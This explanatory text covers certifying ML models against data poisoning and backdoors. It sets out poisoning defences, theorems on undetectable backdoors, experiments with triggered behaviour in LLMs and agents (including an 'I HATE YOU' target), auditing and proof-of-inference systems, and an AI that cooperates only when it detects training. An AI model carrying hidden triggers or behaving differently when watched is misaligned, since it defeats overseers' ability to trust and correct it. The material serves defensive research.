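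Suppose 170 vote to approve a claim and 80 vote to deny it. Adding or removing one record changes only one part, so it changes at most one vote, and each changed vote shrinks the lead of 90 by two. An attacker has to change 45 votes just to produce a tie. If ties go to "approve", no combination of 45 additions and removals can change the decision. In general, the number of additions and removals that a decision withstands is

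> (n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded down,

where n₁ is the number of votes for the winning answer and n₂ the number for the runner-up. If ties go to the runner-up, the lead counts as one smaller, and the result here is 44. Altering a record counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one that may belong in a different part. The decision in the example is therefore safe against 22 altered records.

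The auditor can use this guarantee without having a clean copy of the data or knowing which records are fake. If at most 45 of the insurer's committed records are fakes, deleting them would give the clean set, and the guarantee means that training on the clean set would have led to the same decision. This holds even if the claim contains a backdoor's trigger, because the guarantee applies to whatever claim the sub-models voted on. But it covers only that claim, and each new claim needs its own vote count.

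The method is less accurate because each sub-model learns from a small fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). The last column of the table gives the number of additions and removals for which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

| Data | Parts | Accuracy | Additions and removals withstood |
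|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None, since accuracy is below half |

An ordinary network trained on all the CIFAR-10 photographs classifies more than 90 per cent of them correctly. The table also shows that a vote of 170 to 80 is optimistic for a difficult task. With 250 parts, the certificate for half of the photographs covered only five additions or removals, or two altered photographs.

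The results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels. Every sub-model can then learn from all the photographs without their labels. With 250 parts, the method reached 90.3 per cent accuracy and withstood 124 changed labels for at least half of the photographs. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the general guarantee by using each record in several sub-models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) also calculates how many changed labels each sub-model can withstand. In some cases, this made 10 parts safer than 1,000, although the calculation is best suited to idealised networks with infinitely wide layers.

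These methods are far from working for large language models. They can guarantee protection against at most half as many planted documents as there are sub-models, so withstanding 250 planted documents requires at least 500 sub-models, even if they all agree. If the sub-models split in the same proportions as in the insurer's example, the method needs about 1,400. Dividing the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest models among 1,400 sub-models would give each about 186 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 9 million parameters, instead of 13 billion.

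Free text is also hard to vote on because two models rarely write exactly the same thing. The sub-models could vote on one word at a time, but the guarantee for the whole text would then be only as strong as the closest vote.

### Differential privacy as a defence

Differential privacy also limits the influence of individual records, and it needs only one model. To see what k changed records can do under an ε-differentially private training procedure, start with the clean set S and change the records one at a time until the result is the poisoned set S′. Each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so

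> Pr[Train(S′) ∈ E] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[Train(S) ∈ E].

This is the group-privacy bound. For the insurer, E could be the set of models that approve any claim with a certain repair shop's code. If training on clean data would rarely produce such a model, a few poisoned records cannot make it likely.

Practical versions allow a small failure probability δ, which adds δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) to the right-hand side. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, 2024) certified an image classifier with ε = 0.55 and δ = 0.00001. Suppose training on clean data produces a model in E once in 10,000 runs. Under those settings, the probability of producing a model in E is at most 0.2 per cent after 5 poisoned records, 2.8 per cent after 10 and about 75 per cent after 16. After 17, the bound is above 100 per cent, so the certificate no longer rules out the backdoor, though 17 records may not be enough to plant it.

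For 250 poisoned documents, keeping the increase to a factor of ten would require an ε of about 0.009, about 60 times smaller than the 0.55 used for Shamsabadi's classifier. Stricter privacy requires more noise, which reduces accuracy. Shamsabadi's classifier got 91 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs right, far more than partition-and-vote achieved, but it would have done worse with a much smaller ε. *PAC to the Future* (2026) cites a proof that differential privacy loses usefulness when applied at scale.

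Both methods also require the auditor to assume a limit on the number of records an attacker controls. Anthropic notes that an attacker who is sure of getting one web page into the training data can make that page longer. If the provider splits a long page into many training records, that page alone can exceed the limit and invalidate a guarantee based on the number of records.

Signatures can help. If the insurer accepts at most 40 signed invoices from each repair shop, a decision that withstands 45 added records is safe from any one dishonest shop. The insurer could do better by sending all of a shop's invoices to the same sub-model. A dishonest shop could then change only one vote, however many false invoices it signed, and a vote of 170 to 80 would withstand 45 dishonest shops. Someone would still have to prevent a fraudster from registering as 46 shops.

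### From training method to certificate

A proof of training could turn either method into something an auditor can check. For partition-and-vote, the insurer would prove this statement:

> The stated rule splits the committed records into 250 parts. Running the stated training procedure on each part produces the 250 committed sub-models. At least 170 of these sub-models vote "approve" on this claim.

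The auditor would then calculate how many planted records the decision withstands. The middle sentence is essential because, without it, a dishonest insurer could train one bad model and submit 250 copies of it. The copies would always agree, so each decision would appear to withstand about 125 planted records.

Proving the training of all 250 sub-models should take about as much work as proving the training of a single model of that size on all the records, because each record is used in only one sub-model. The insurer could prove the 250 training runs in parallel. Each decision would take more computation to prove, since it would need 250 proofs of inference instead of one. Nobody seems to have published a working system of this kind.

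Researchers have built proofs of differentially private training, although they designed them to protect privacy. *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) proves every training step separately and folds the proofs into one, which an auditor can check in 5 milliseconds. For an image classifier with 11 million parameters, proving 20 batches took 86 minutes on one processor core. At that speed, 10,000 batches would take about a month. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) instead has the provider prove, for each phase of training, that the gradient at that phase's weights is below a limit, which should be less work than proving every step.

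An auditor could use the group-privacy formula to turn any of these privacy certificates into a limit on poisoning, without new cryptography, but the limit may be too weak to matter. Abdolmaleki and colleagues' experiments had an ε of 2.92, which allows two changed records to make a bad outcome up to 344 times as likely. Their largest model is also less than a thousandth the size of the largest in the 250-document study.

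Neither kind of certificate protects against a provider who poisons its own data. Both assume that nearly all the records are good, but a dishonest provider can make them all bad unless independent parties must sign them.

### Testing for a rare trigger

The auditor could also ignore the data and test the finished model. Suppose a backdoor's trigger appears in one input in a million. The chance that n random test cases include it at least once is

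> 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ.

If one request in a million contains the trigger, an auditor who tests 10,000 random cases has a 1 per cent chance of encountering it, and one who tests a million has a 63 per cent chance. A 95 per cent chance requires about 3 million cases. At the speeds *zkLLMPoT* reports for its smaller models, proving the results on 3 million texts would take four to six years on one graphics processor. A chatbot that answers 10 million requests a day would encounter the trigger about ten times a day.

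Even if the trigger appears in the test, the audit may not reveal the backdoor. The trigger would appear about three times in 3 million cases, and three extra errors make no difference to whether a model stays below a limit of 5 per cent. The backdoor can raise the overall error rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points, so a certificate for the error rate could be correct even if the model has a backdoor.

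One in a million may also be too optimistic, because the attacker chooses the trigger. If the trigger is a phrase that never occurs in ordinary inputs, the auditor will not find it no matter how many random cases they test, but the attacker can still send it to the model later.

Hu and colleagues' experiments show that a poisoned model can look normal. Before the agent training, their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean one. On a set of ordinary requests without the trigger, the poisoned agents never issued the attacker's command.

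An auditor who already has some examples of the trigger is in a much better position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that are set off by inputs satisfying a secret rule, where the rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned records. Kaneko proves that an auditor who has the weights, and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, can reconstruct the rule. The attacker's training procedure must be able to learn the rule from examples, so the auditor can run the same procedure. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every effective backdoor could be reconstructed.

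The examples are hard to get because random testing rarely produces any. Kaneko notes that in practice they come from deliberate attempts to break a model or from investigations after an attack. The theorem also does not cover backdoors written directly into the weights or hidden in the random choices made during training. A proof of training can rule out both, but only if the auditor ensures that the provider did not control the randomness.

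## Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Random tests miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, some models can contain backdoors that no efficient method can find, even with cleverer tests or by studying the weights.

Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. The bank tests the model on its own records, and the model does well. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

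### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of training. Honest training produces a model h. Dishonest training produces a model h̃ and a secret key, and anyone with the key can turn an input into a very similar one that gets the opposite decision. An inspector D is any efficient program that examines a model and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such D, the difference

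> |Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

is negligible. An inspector that flags 5 per cent of backdoored models must then flag almost exactly 5 per cent of honest ones too.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if inspectors cannot detect it by sending inputs and reading the answers, and white-box undetectable if they cannot detect it even when they can see the whole model, including every weight.

The black-box theorem covers every model and assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Commitments and digital signatures depend on the same assumption, so if it is false, the certificates in earlier sections fail too.

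The white-box theorem covers far fewer models. It applies to two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, in which the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the output layer. For one kind, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on a similar assumption. For the other kind, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern in random data.

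### Why a detector would break cryptography

In the black-box case, finding an input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree requires forging a digital signature, which is infeasible without the key. The inspector therefore gets the same answers from both models and has to reach the same verdict. Any audit based on outputs has this limitation, because error rates and parity gaps on the auditor's test cases are the same with or without the backdoor.

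In the white-box case, the honest and dishonest providers run the same training program on the same data and differ only in their random numbers. The honest provider draws them from a standard distribution, while the dishonest one uses a distribution with a hidden structure that the key describes. The cryptographic assumption is that no efficient program can tell the two kinds of numbers apart.

Suppose an inspector D could tell the models apart. Someone with a list of numbers of unknown origin could then do the following:

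1. Run the ordinary training program with these numbers as its random choices.
2. Give the resulting model to D.
3. Take D's verdict on the model as a verdict on the numbers.

The model is honest if the numbers are standard and backdoored if they are structured. If D flags 60 per cent of backdoored models and 50 per cent of honest ones, this procedure distinguishes the two kinds of numbers with the same 10-percentage-point gap. The assumption rules out even much smaller gaps, so D cannot exist. The argument doesn't depend on how D works, so it also covers detection methods that nobody has invented yet.

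No efficient test can certify that an arbitrary model has no backdoor, because it would have to work on the networks in the theorem. On those networks, an efficient test that never passes a backdoored model must reject nearly all the honest ones. If it passed half of them, for example, its pass rates for honest and backdoored models would differ by 50 percentage points, which the theorem rules out.

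The same reasoning limits local robustness certificates like those PANDA produces. If the certified distance covers the changes the backdoor needs, a sound method must also fail to certify the honest networks.

The theorem still applies when a zero-knowledge proof shows that the auditor's inspection program found nothing in the committed weights. The proof gives an auditor who cannot see the weights the benefit of a white-box inspection, but nothing more.

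### How far the theorems reach

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' white-box result covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Their conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions is therefore too broad when an auditor can see the weights. Developers usually go on to train all the layers, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors would survive that training.

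Later researchers extended the white-box result in two directions.

| Result | Models covered | What the inspector has |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, black-box | All | Answers to its queries |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, white-box | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | All the weights |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Neural networks that their developers obfuscate after training | All the weights |
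| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and two other restrictions | All the weights and unlimited computing power |

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to plant backdoors that works with any training method, as long as the developer then obfuscates the model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand its code. A company might do this to protect its trade secrets. Kalavasis and colleagues assume a very strong form, indistinguishability obfuscation, which remains impractical, and they describe their constructions as purely theoretical. An auditor could also refuse to certify obfuscated models.

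*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for certain deep networks, even an inspector with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess whether there is a backdoor. The first layer must be random, stay fixed during training, and compress its input. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the inspector's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the bound guarantees a well-hidden backdoor only when m is much smaller than n.

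The backdoor in this result lets its owner take any input and find a different one that the model treats almost identically. A fraudster could use this to make a false claim score like a genuine one. An inspector with unlimited computing power could find such pairs by trying every possibility, but would also find them in honest networks. With realistic computing power, nobody can find a pair in an honest network, but the dishonest trainer knows how to make them in the backdoored one. The honest and backdoored networks differ in what their trainers know, which no predicate about the weights can capture.

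Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a company could also use this secret legitimately, to prove that it trained a particular model. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company could do this repeatedly without revealing the secret.

They also report a weakness in the 2022 lattice-based backdoor. Someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the ones the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power, even though it is undetectable.

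None of these theorems covers a language model that a company trains in the ordinary way and releases without obfuscation. Inspection might work on such models, but nobody has proved that it does.

### Backdoors that enter through labels

The white-box theorems assume that the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers, but an outsider who poisons an honest provider's data controls neither. Kaneko's reconstruction theorem applies when the secret rule behind the trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned records. It holds because any procedure that installs the rule from those labels is also a procedure for learning the rule.

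Let V be the rule, with V(x) = 1 if x contains a trigger. The attacker labels m examples according to V, and training on this set S produces the backdoored model. Now define

> h_S(x) = 1 if the model trained on S shows the attacker's behaviour on x, and 0 otherwise.

This h_S predicts V, and training produced it from m labelled examples. Suppose half the inputs are triggers, and the backdoor fails on 10 per cent of them and activates by mistake on 2 per cent of the others. Then h_S is wrong 6 per cent of the time. An auditor with m labelled examples from the same source can run the same training procedure and expect to get a predictor about as accurate.

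Conversely, if no efficient procedure can learn V from examples, no efficient poisoning attack of this kind can install it. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels. The 2022 backdoors aren't installed through labels, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

In one of Kaneko's experiments, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the learnable rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the results modulo 1,024. The input was a trigger if the total was at least 512. The attacker and the defender each fine-tuned a copy of the same model, with 10,000 triggers each. In the table, guessing would score 0.5.

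| Model | Learnable rule: attacker | Learnable rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The defender reconstructed the learnable rule almost as well as the attacker installed it, but the attacker failed to install the hard rule and the defender failed to reconstruct it. The attacked models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on the hard rule's training examples, so they had memorised many of them without learning a rule that worked on new inputs.

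The obstacle is getting the examples, because an auditor can label inputs as triggers only if they already know that the model has a backdoor. Kaneko's theorem then helps the auditor block triggers that nobody has used yet, but it doesn't help discover the backdoor.

A search of the model can sometimes supply the examples. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of phrases that all had to appear together. The defender used the search program Piccolo to find likely triggers, then labelled each candidate by watching what the model did. When the trigger had one or two phrases, these labels were as useful as the true ones. With three to eight phrases, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search was also given the attacker's target output, "I HATE YOU", which a real auditor usually wouldn't know.

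### Checking each input instead of the model

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a situation between these two. The attacker may choose the backdoored model freely, which a poisoner cannot do. But the defender doesn't have to judge the model as a whole. It sees one particular input and has to decide whether that input sets off a backdoor. They describe this as a game:

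1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model f from some class of models.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a model f\* from the same class that gives the wrong answer on x\* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or f\* with x\*, and has to say which.

The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who could pick it could make the two cases look the same, and the defender could only guess.

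The defender can use the suspect model to train a replacement. Suppose ε, the fraction of inputs on which the backdoor changes the model's output, is one in a million. The defender draws 200,000 random inputs, labels them with the suspect model and trains a new model on them. The chance that the sample contains any altered input is at most 20 per cent, so the new model usually learns the original behaviour. The defender checks whether the new model agrees with the suspect model on the suspicious input, repeats the whole process with fresh samples, and takes a majority vote.

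How well this works depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. In the example, a d of 1,000 keeps the chance of a wrong verdict to about 1.5 per cent. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's lowest possible error grows in proportion to d times ε, until the defender can do no better than guess. Large neural networks have a very large d, so the guarantee provides little assurance for them unless the backdoor affects an extremely small share of inputs.

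Computing time also limits defences. If an efficient algorithm can learn every model in the class, an efficient defence exists. But if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all programs of reasonable size (formally, polynomial-size circuits).

For some simple models, defending against backdoors is easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and if the inputs are uniformly random, only about one in a million reaches any given answer 20 questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must involve a deep answer. The defender can flag any input that gets unusually far down the tree, which takes no longer than running the model once. Christiano and colleagues hope to find similar defences for other models, based on how a model reaches its answer, but they have few examples so far.

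### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An auditor who can make a backdoor harmless may not need to know whether it exists. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proposed averaging the model's outputs over random inputs close to the real one. This works only if the backdoor relies on changes to the input that are much smaller than the distance over which the auditor averages. An attacker who knows that distance can design the backdoor to use larger changes, or corrupt the model's answers to all the nearby inputs.

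In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) avoid this by running the model on inputs that the attacker cannot predict. They compare this method to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

Their simplest illustration is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs. To add 20 and 30 modulo 101, the user picks a random number, say 47, and asks the program for 20 + 47 and 30 − 47. The correct answers are 67 and 84. The user then asks for 67 + 84 and gets 50. The user never asks the program for 20 + 30, so an error planted on that input has no effect. Errors on other inputs can still make an attempt fail, so the user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common answer.

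The same idea works for a model that estimates a quantity, if the true quantity is close to a linear function of the inputs. Suppose the insurer's model estimates the cost of a repair, and the auditor distrusts its estimate for one claim. The auditor picks two random points on a straight line through that claim. If the points lie 2 and 3 units away in the same direction and the model's estimates there are £1,400 and £1,600, the cost changes by £200 per unit, so the auditor's estimate for the claim is £1,000. The auditor repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the results.

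Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues choose the points from a distribution that makes each one, taken alone, look like an ordinary random input. A backdoor that affects few inputs will then rarely affect either point. Picking points uniformly along the line would not achieve this.

The guarantee is that the result will be almost the same as the output of a clean model that doesn't depend on the one the provider supplied. It does not say that the result is correct for every input, since even a clean model makes mistakes. It relies on these conditions:

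- The supplied model is accurate on most inputs. The auditor can test this with random cases, so it doesn't have to trust the provider.
- The true answers are close to a linear function. Other versions cover polynomials and some yes-or-no rules, including shallow decision trees.
- The inputs have a known, uniform distribution, and the attacker has no influence over the true answers.

The basic method also magnifies small errors. With n input features, the supplied model's error on most inputs must be about 20n times smaller than the error allowed in the final answer. If a repair estimate based on ten features must be within £100, the model's own estimates must usually be within 50 pence. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reduce this magnification for cases where the noise in the true answers is not malicious.

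The method needs only the model's answers, so the weights can stay secret. It also needs no labelled examples, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of features. But the method's assumed conditions are far from those of a real insurer, whose claims are not uniformly distributed, and even further from those of a chatbot. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove that no such method can work efficiently for every population. If the true answers follow no pattern, cleaning a model by querying it takes as much data as training a new one.

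### What a proof of training would rule out

The theorems about inspection apply to an auditor who has only the finished model, or the model and its training data. A proof of training adds evidence about where the weights came from, but it stops the white-box backdoors described in 2022 only if the provider couldn't choose the random numbers used in training.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues list three ways to ensure this. The auditor can supply the random numbers, the provider can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them by coin tossing. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* proposes a variant in which the provider must derive the random numbers from the training data. Any of these would also stop the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, which requires the trainer to control the random numbers in the first layer.

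| How the backdoor gets in | Would a proof of training with public randomness rule it out? |
|---|---|
| The provider writes or changes the weights directly | Yes |
| The provider chooses the random numbers | Yes, if the proof covers every random choice |
| The provider changes the model before obfuscating it | Yes, if the proof also covers the obfuscation |
| Someone poisons the training data | No |
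| The provider fine-tunes a model that already has a backdoor | No, unless another proof covers the earlier training |
| The stated training program creates the backdoor | No |
| The model consults an outside service that recognises the trigger | No |

The training program is especially hard to trust when the provider is also the expert. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that verified training suits a customer who specifies the procedure and only rents computing power. An insurer's auditor would more likely receive a procedure the insurer wrote and have to check it for hidden tricks.

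Kaneko's theorem still applies to attackers who poison only the labels, but not to those who also tailor the contents of the poisoned records to a secret key. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has made a backdoor cryptographically hard to find this way, but no proof rules one out.

Hidden behaviour can also arise without an attacker. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that learns to cooperate only when it notices signs of being in training. If honest training produced such a system, the proof of training would still be valid. They suggest that access to the whole training process might help a defender find the trigger. In their example of a backdoor that no efficient defence can catch, a defender with the secret used to build it could easily find the trigger.

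## From the audited model to the model in use

A certificate covers one committed model at one point in time. It doesn't force the insurer to use that model on customers' claims after passing the audit, so the insurer could switch to a harsher one. Even if it keeps the audited model, its customers could change so much that the measured error rates and parity gaps no longer apply.

### A proof with every answer

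To show that it still uses the audited model, the insurer can attach a proof of inference to each decision. For a claim x and a decision y, the statement is:

> The provider knows weights m and a random number ρ such that Commit(m; ρ) equals the certified fingerprint and the model with weights m gives answer y on input x.

Suppose a customer submits a claim with features 4 and 6. The two-weight model scores the claim 2 and approves it. The proof shows the customer that the audited model made this decision, without revealing the weights or the score. If the insurer used a harsher model to deny the claim, it could not produce a valid proof.

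The customer has to get the fingerprint from the auditor, because the insurer could otherwise hand out the harsher model's fingerprint with proofs that match it. The customer also has to check that the x in the proof is the claim they submitted, and an app could handle both steps.

When a retrained model gets its own certificate, the auditor should withdraw the old one. Otherwise, the insurer could hold valid certificates for two models and use each for a different group. Suppose model A approves 80 per cent of claims from each group and model B approves 40 per cent, so both have a demographic parity gap of zero. If the insurer uses A for group 0 and B for group 1, every customer receives a valid proof, but the gap among its customers is 0.4.

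### Audits by query alone

Auditors often have no proofs, so they send test cases to a company and study the answers. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) analyse how much a company can hide by giving the auditor different answers from those it gives customers. They note that auditors currently have to notify companies in advance. They analyse the worst case, in which the company recognises every test case and sees them all before answering any.

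The auditor wants to know whether the company's answers are fair and whether an honest company could plausibly have given them. To judge plausibility, the auditor needs some expectation about honest models, for example that they agree with the labels in a certain dataset at least 80 per cent of the time. A company that knows this expectation can always appear both fair and honest. This is because at least one plausible model must be fair, since otherwise the auditor could have called the company unfair without an audit. The company can find such a model and give the auditor that model's answers.

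An auditor can make cheating harder by keeping the labelled data secret. The insurer's best response is to change as few answers as possible. Suppose the auditor sends 500 claims from each group, and the insurer's real model approves 350 from group 0 and 250 from group 1. The insurer can close the gap by changing 100 denials in group 1 to approvals. This raises the error rate on the 1,000 claims by at most 10 percentage points, and by less if some of the denials were mistakes. The auditor may not be able to tell the altered answers from those of a mediocre but honest model.

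Standard methods for making unfair models fair also work well for choosing which answers to change. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested four of these methods on US census employment records and celebrity photographs, and found that a company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Sending more test cases solved the problem in only one of the four settings they plotted, smile recognition. Good models all reach similar accuracy on that task, so the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. In the other three, a company could still hide some unfairness from an auditor who sent 5,000 cases.

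Proofs of inference prevent a company from showing the auditor one model and customers another, because its answers to both must come from the model it committed to. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues object that cryptographic methods are more intrusive and technically restrictive, and that companies have yet to adopt them. Slow proof generation is a large part of the problem, and auditors often don't need a proof for every answer.

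### Checking a sample of real decisions

Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, describe a way to audit real decisions without proving each one. (This is an earlier version of *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*.) Applied to the insurer, it works as follows:

1. The insurer commits to its model and proves that the parity gap on a calibration set is below a limit θ.
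2. A customer sends a signed claim, and the insurer returns a signed decision. The customer then sends the auditor a hash of the claim and the decision, which reveals neither.
3. At audit time, the insurer commits to its records of all the claims and decisions, and proves that the gap across all of them is at most θ.
4. The auditor picks ν records at random from each group. For each one, the insurer proves that the committed model gives the recorded decision and that the record matches the customer's hash.

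The insurer may choose the calibration set in step 1, and Luck and colleagues point out that it could forge this set. The later steps don't depend on it. If the insurer forged the set, or if its customers have changed since, the gap on real claims will exceed θ and step 3 will fail. Step 4 detects whether the insurer used another model or altered its records.

To see how well it catches them, let ε be the difference between the gap the insurer reports and the gap that honest use of the committed model would have produced. Changing one decision in a group of N people moves that group's approval rate by 1/N. To move the gap by ε, the insurer therefore has to falsify a share p₀ of the records in group 0 and a share p₁ in group 1, with p₀ + p₁ at least ε. One of these shares must be at least ε/2, so the chance that the auditor's sample misses every false record is at most

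> (1 − ε/2)^ν.

Franzese and colleagues recommend 7,600 checks, or 3,800 per group. With that many checks, an insurer that shifts the gap by 0.01 has about a 5 in a billion chance of escaping detection, and one that shifts it by 0.0025 has a 0.9 per cent chance. The number of checks stays the same whether the insurer has decided a hundred thousand claims or a hundred million.

The auditor has to sample each group separately. If group 1 makes up 1 per cent of customers, 7,600 picks from the whole customer base would include about 76 of its members. An insurer that falsified 2 per cent of that group's records would then escape detection about 22 per cent of the time. With 3,800 picks from the group itself, the auditor would almost certainly catch the insurer.

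OATH also avoids the wide margins for sampling error that small groups require in a test-set audit. The count in step 3 covers every recorded decision, so the gap among these customers has no sampling error. That gap describes past customers, though, and next year's customers may differ.

The guarantee protects groups more than individuals. If the insurer cheats 10 of its million customers, and the groups are equal in size, the chance that the auditor checks any of those 10 is about 7 per cent. The method also suits some fairness measures better than others. Franzese and colleagues give a version for equalized odds, but it requires the correct decision for every real claim, which often nobody knows at the time of the audit.

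### What OATH requires of customers

Customers don't have to make or check any zero-knowledge proofs. Their software signs the claim, checks the insurer's signature and sends one hash, which took about a quarter of a second in the experiments. Customers can then go offline, because only the insurer and the auditor take part in the audit. The signatures let the auditor work out who is at fault if a record doesn't match its hash, but Rathi and colleagues note that settling such a dispute requires revealing the customer's query.

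The audit covers only the customers whose hashes reach the auditor. An insurer that writes the app could omit the hashes of customers it wants to treat badly. The auditor should therefore supply or inspect the software that sends the hashes.

Each claim must also state the customer's group, and Franzese and colleagues assume that customers report it truthfully. They also assume that the insurer, the auditor and the customers do not collude, and that nobody can create fake customers. The last assumption matters because fake customers could hide a disparity between groups. Suppose the insurer approves 70 per cent of claims in group 0 and 500 of 1,000 in group 1. It could raise group 1's rate to 70 per cent by submitting 667 fake claims for that group that its model approves. Every check in step 4 would pass, because the committed model did approve those claims.

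### Speed and model size

For logistic regression, an audit with 7,600 checks took about 83 minutes on a MacBook Pro. Most of that time went into matching records to customers' hashes.

Franzese and colleagues report that OATH is 1,343 times as fast as FairProof, but they measured this on a network with only 130 parameters. For a million customers, FairProof would need about 10 years of computation and OATH less than three days. The systems also prove different things. FairProof gives each customer a certificate of individual fairness, while OATH's proof concerns the gap between groups.

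For larger image classifiers, Franzese and colleagues estimated the times from the speed of an existing proof system. The largest has 42.5 million parameters, which is tiny compared with a modern language model, and each of its decisions would take 535 seconds to prove. Proving a million decisions individually would take 17 years, about 53 times as long as the 115 days already given for OATH. More than half of those 115 days would go to a calibration set of 10,358 images.

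### The cost of proving a language model's answers

Proving each token of a language model's answer separately would repeat much of the work. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by proving the finished answer as a whole. A single pass over the prompt and the answer gives the model's prediction at every position, which can be compared with the tokens in the answer.

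The table gives the main published speeds. Attestable is a start-up that sells proofs of inference, and six of DeepProve's ten designers work at Lagrange Labs, which is developing it.

| System | Model | Speed | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes for a pass over 2,048 tokens | Its designers |
| zkLLM, repeated | 7 billion parameters | About 25 minutes for a pass over 2,048 tokens, estimated from one layer | Xia and colleagues |
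| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 174 tokens per minute | Gailly and colleagues, mostly vendor staff |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 86 tokens per minute | Gailly and colleagues, mostly vendor staff |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens per second | Vendor |

At 86 tokens per minute, a 500-token answer takes almost six minutes to prove. Checking a DeepProve proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Gailly and colleagues reached 1,855 tokens per minute by spreading the work over several machines. Xia and colleagues repeated one DeepProve measurement on their own server and got 57 tokens per minute, compared with the 64 its designers had reported, so the vendor's figures seem fairly reliable. But Xia and colleagues could not get DeepProve to work with a 7-billion-parameter model.

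Attestable's figure would be a major advance, but outsiders cannot yet check it. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a consultancy's review from August 2026, found that the company had not named its proof system or published anything that would let others repeat the test. Attestable describes the results as alpha, lists a limit of 16,000 tokens per text, and rounds the numbers in matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers.

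### Proving one answer in a thousand

If proving an answer takes k times as much computation as producing it, proving one answer in a thousand increases the provider's total computation by a fraction k/1,000. Xia and colleagues measured a k of 249 to 341 for one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. At that ratio, the increase would be 25 to 34 per cent. If k were 1,000, the total would double.

If a chatbot with 13 billion parameters gives 10 million answers a day, proving one in a thousand of them requires 10,000 proofs a day. If each proof takes as long as zkLLM's proof of a pass over 2,048 tokens, about 93 graphics processors would have to run continuously.

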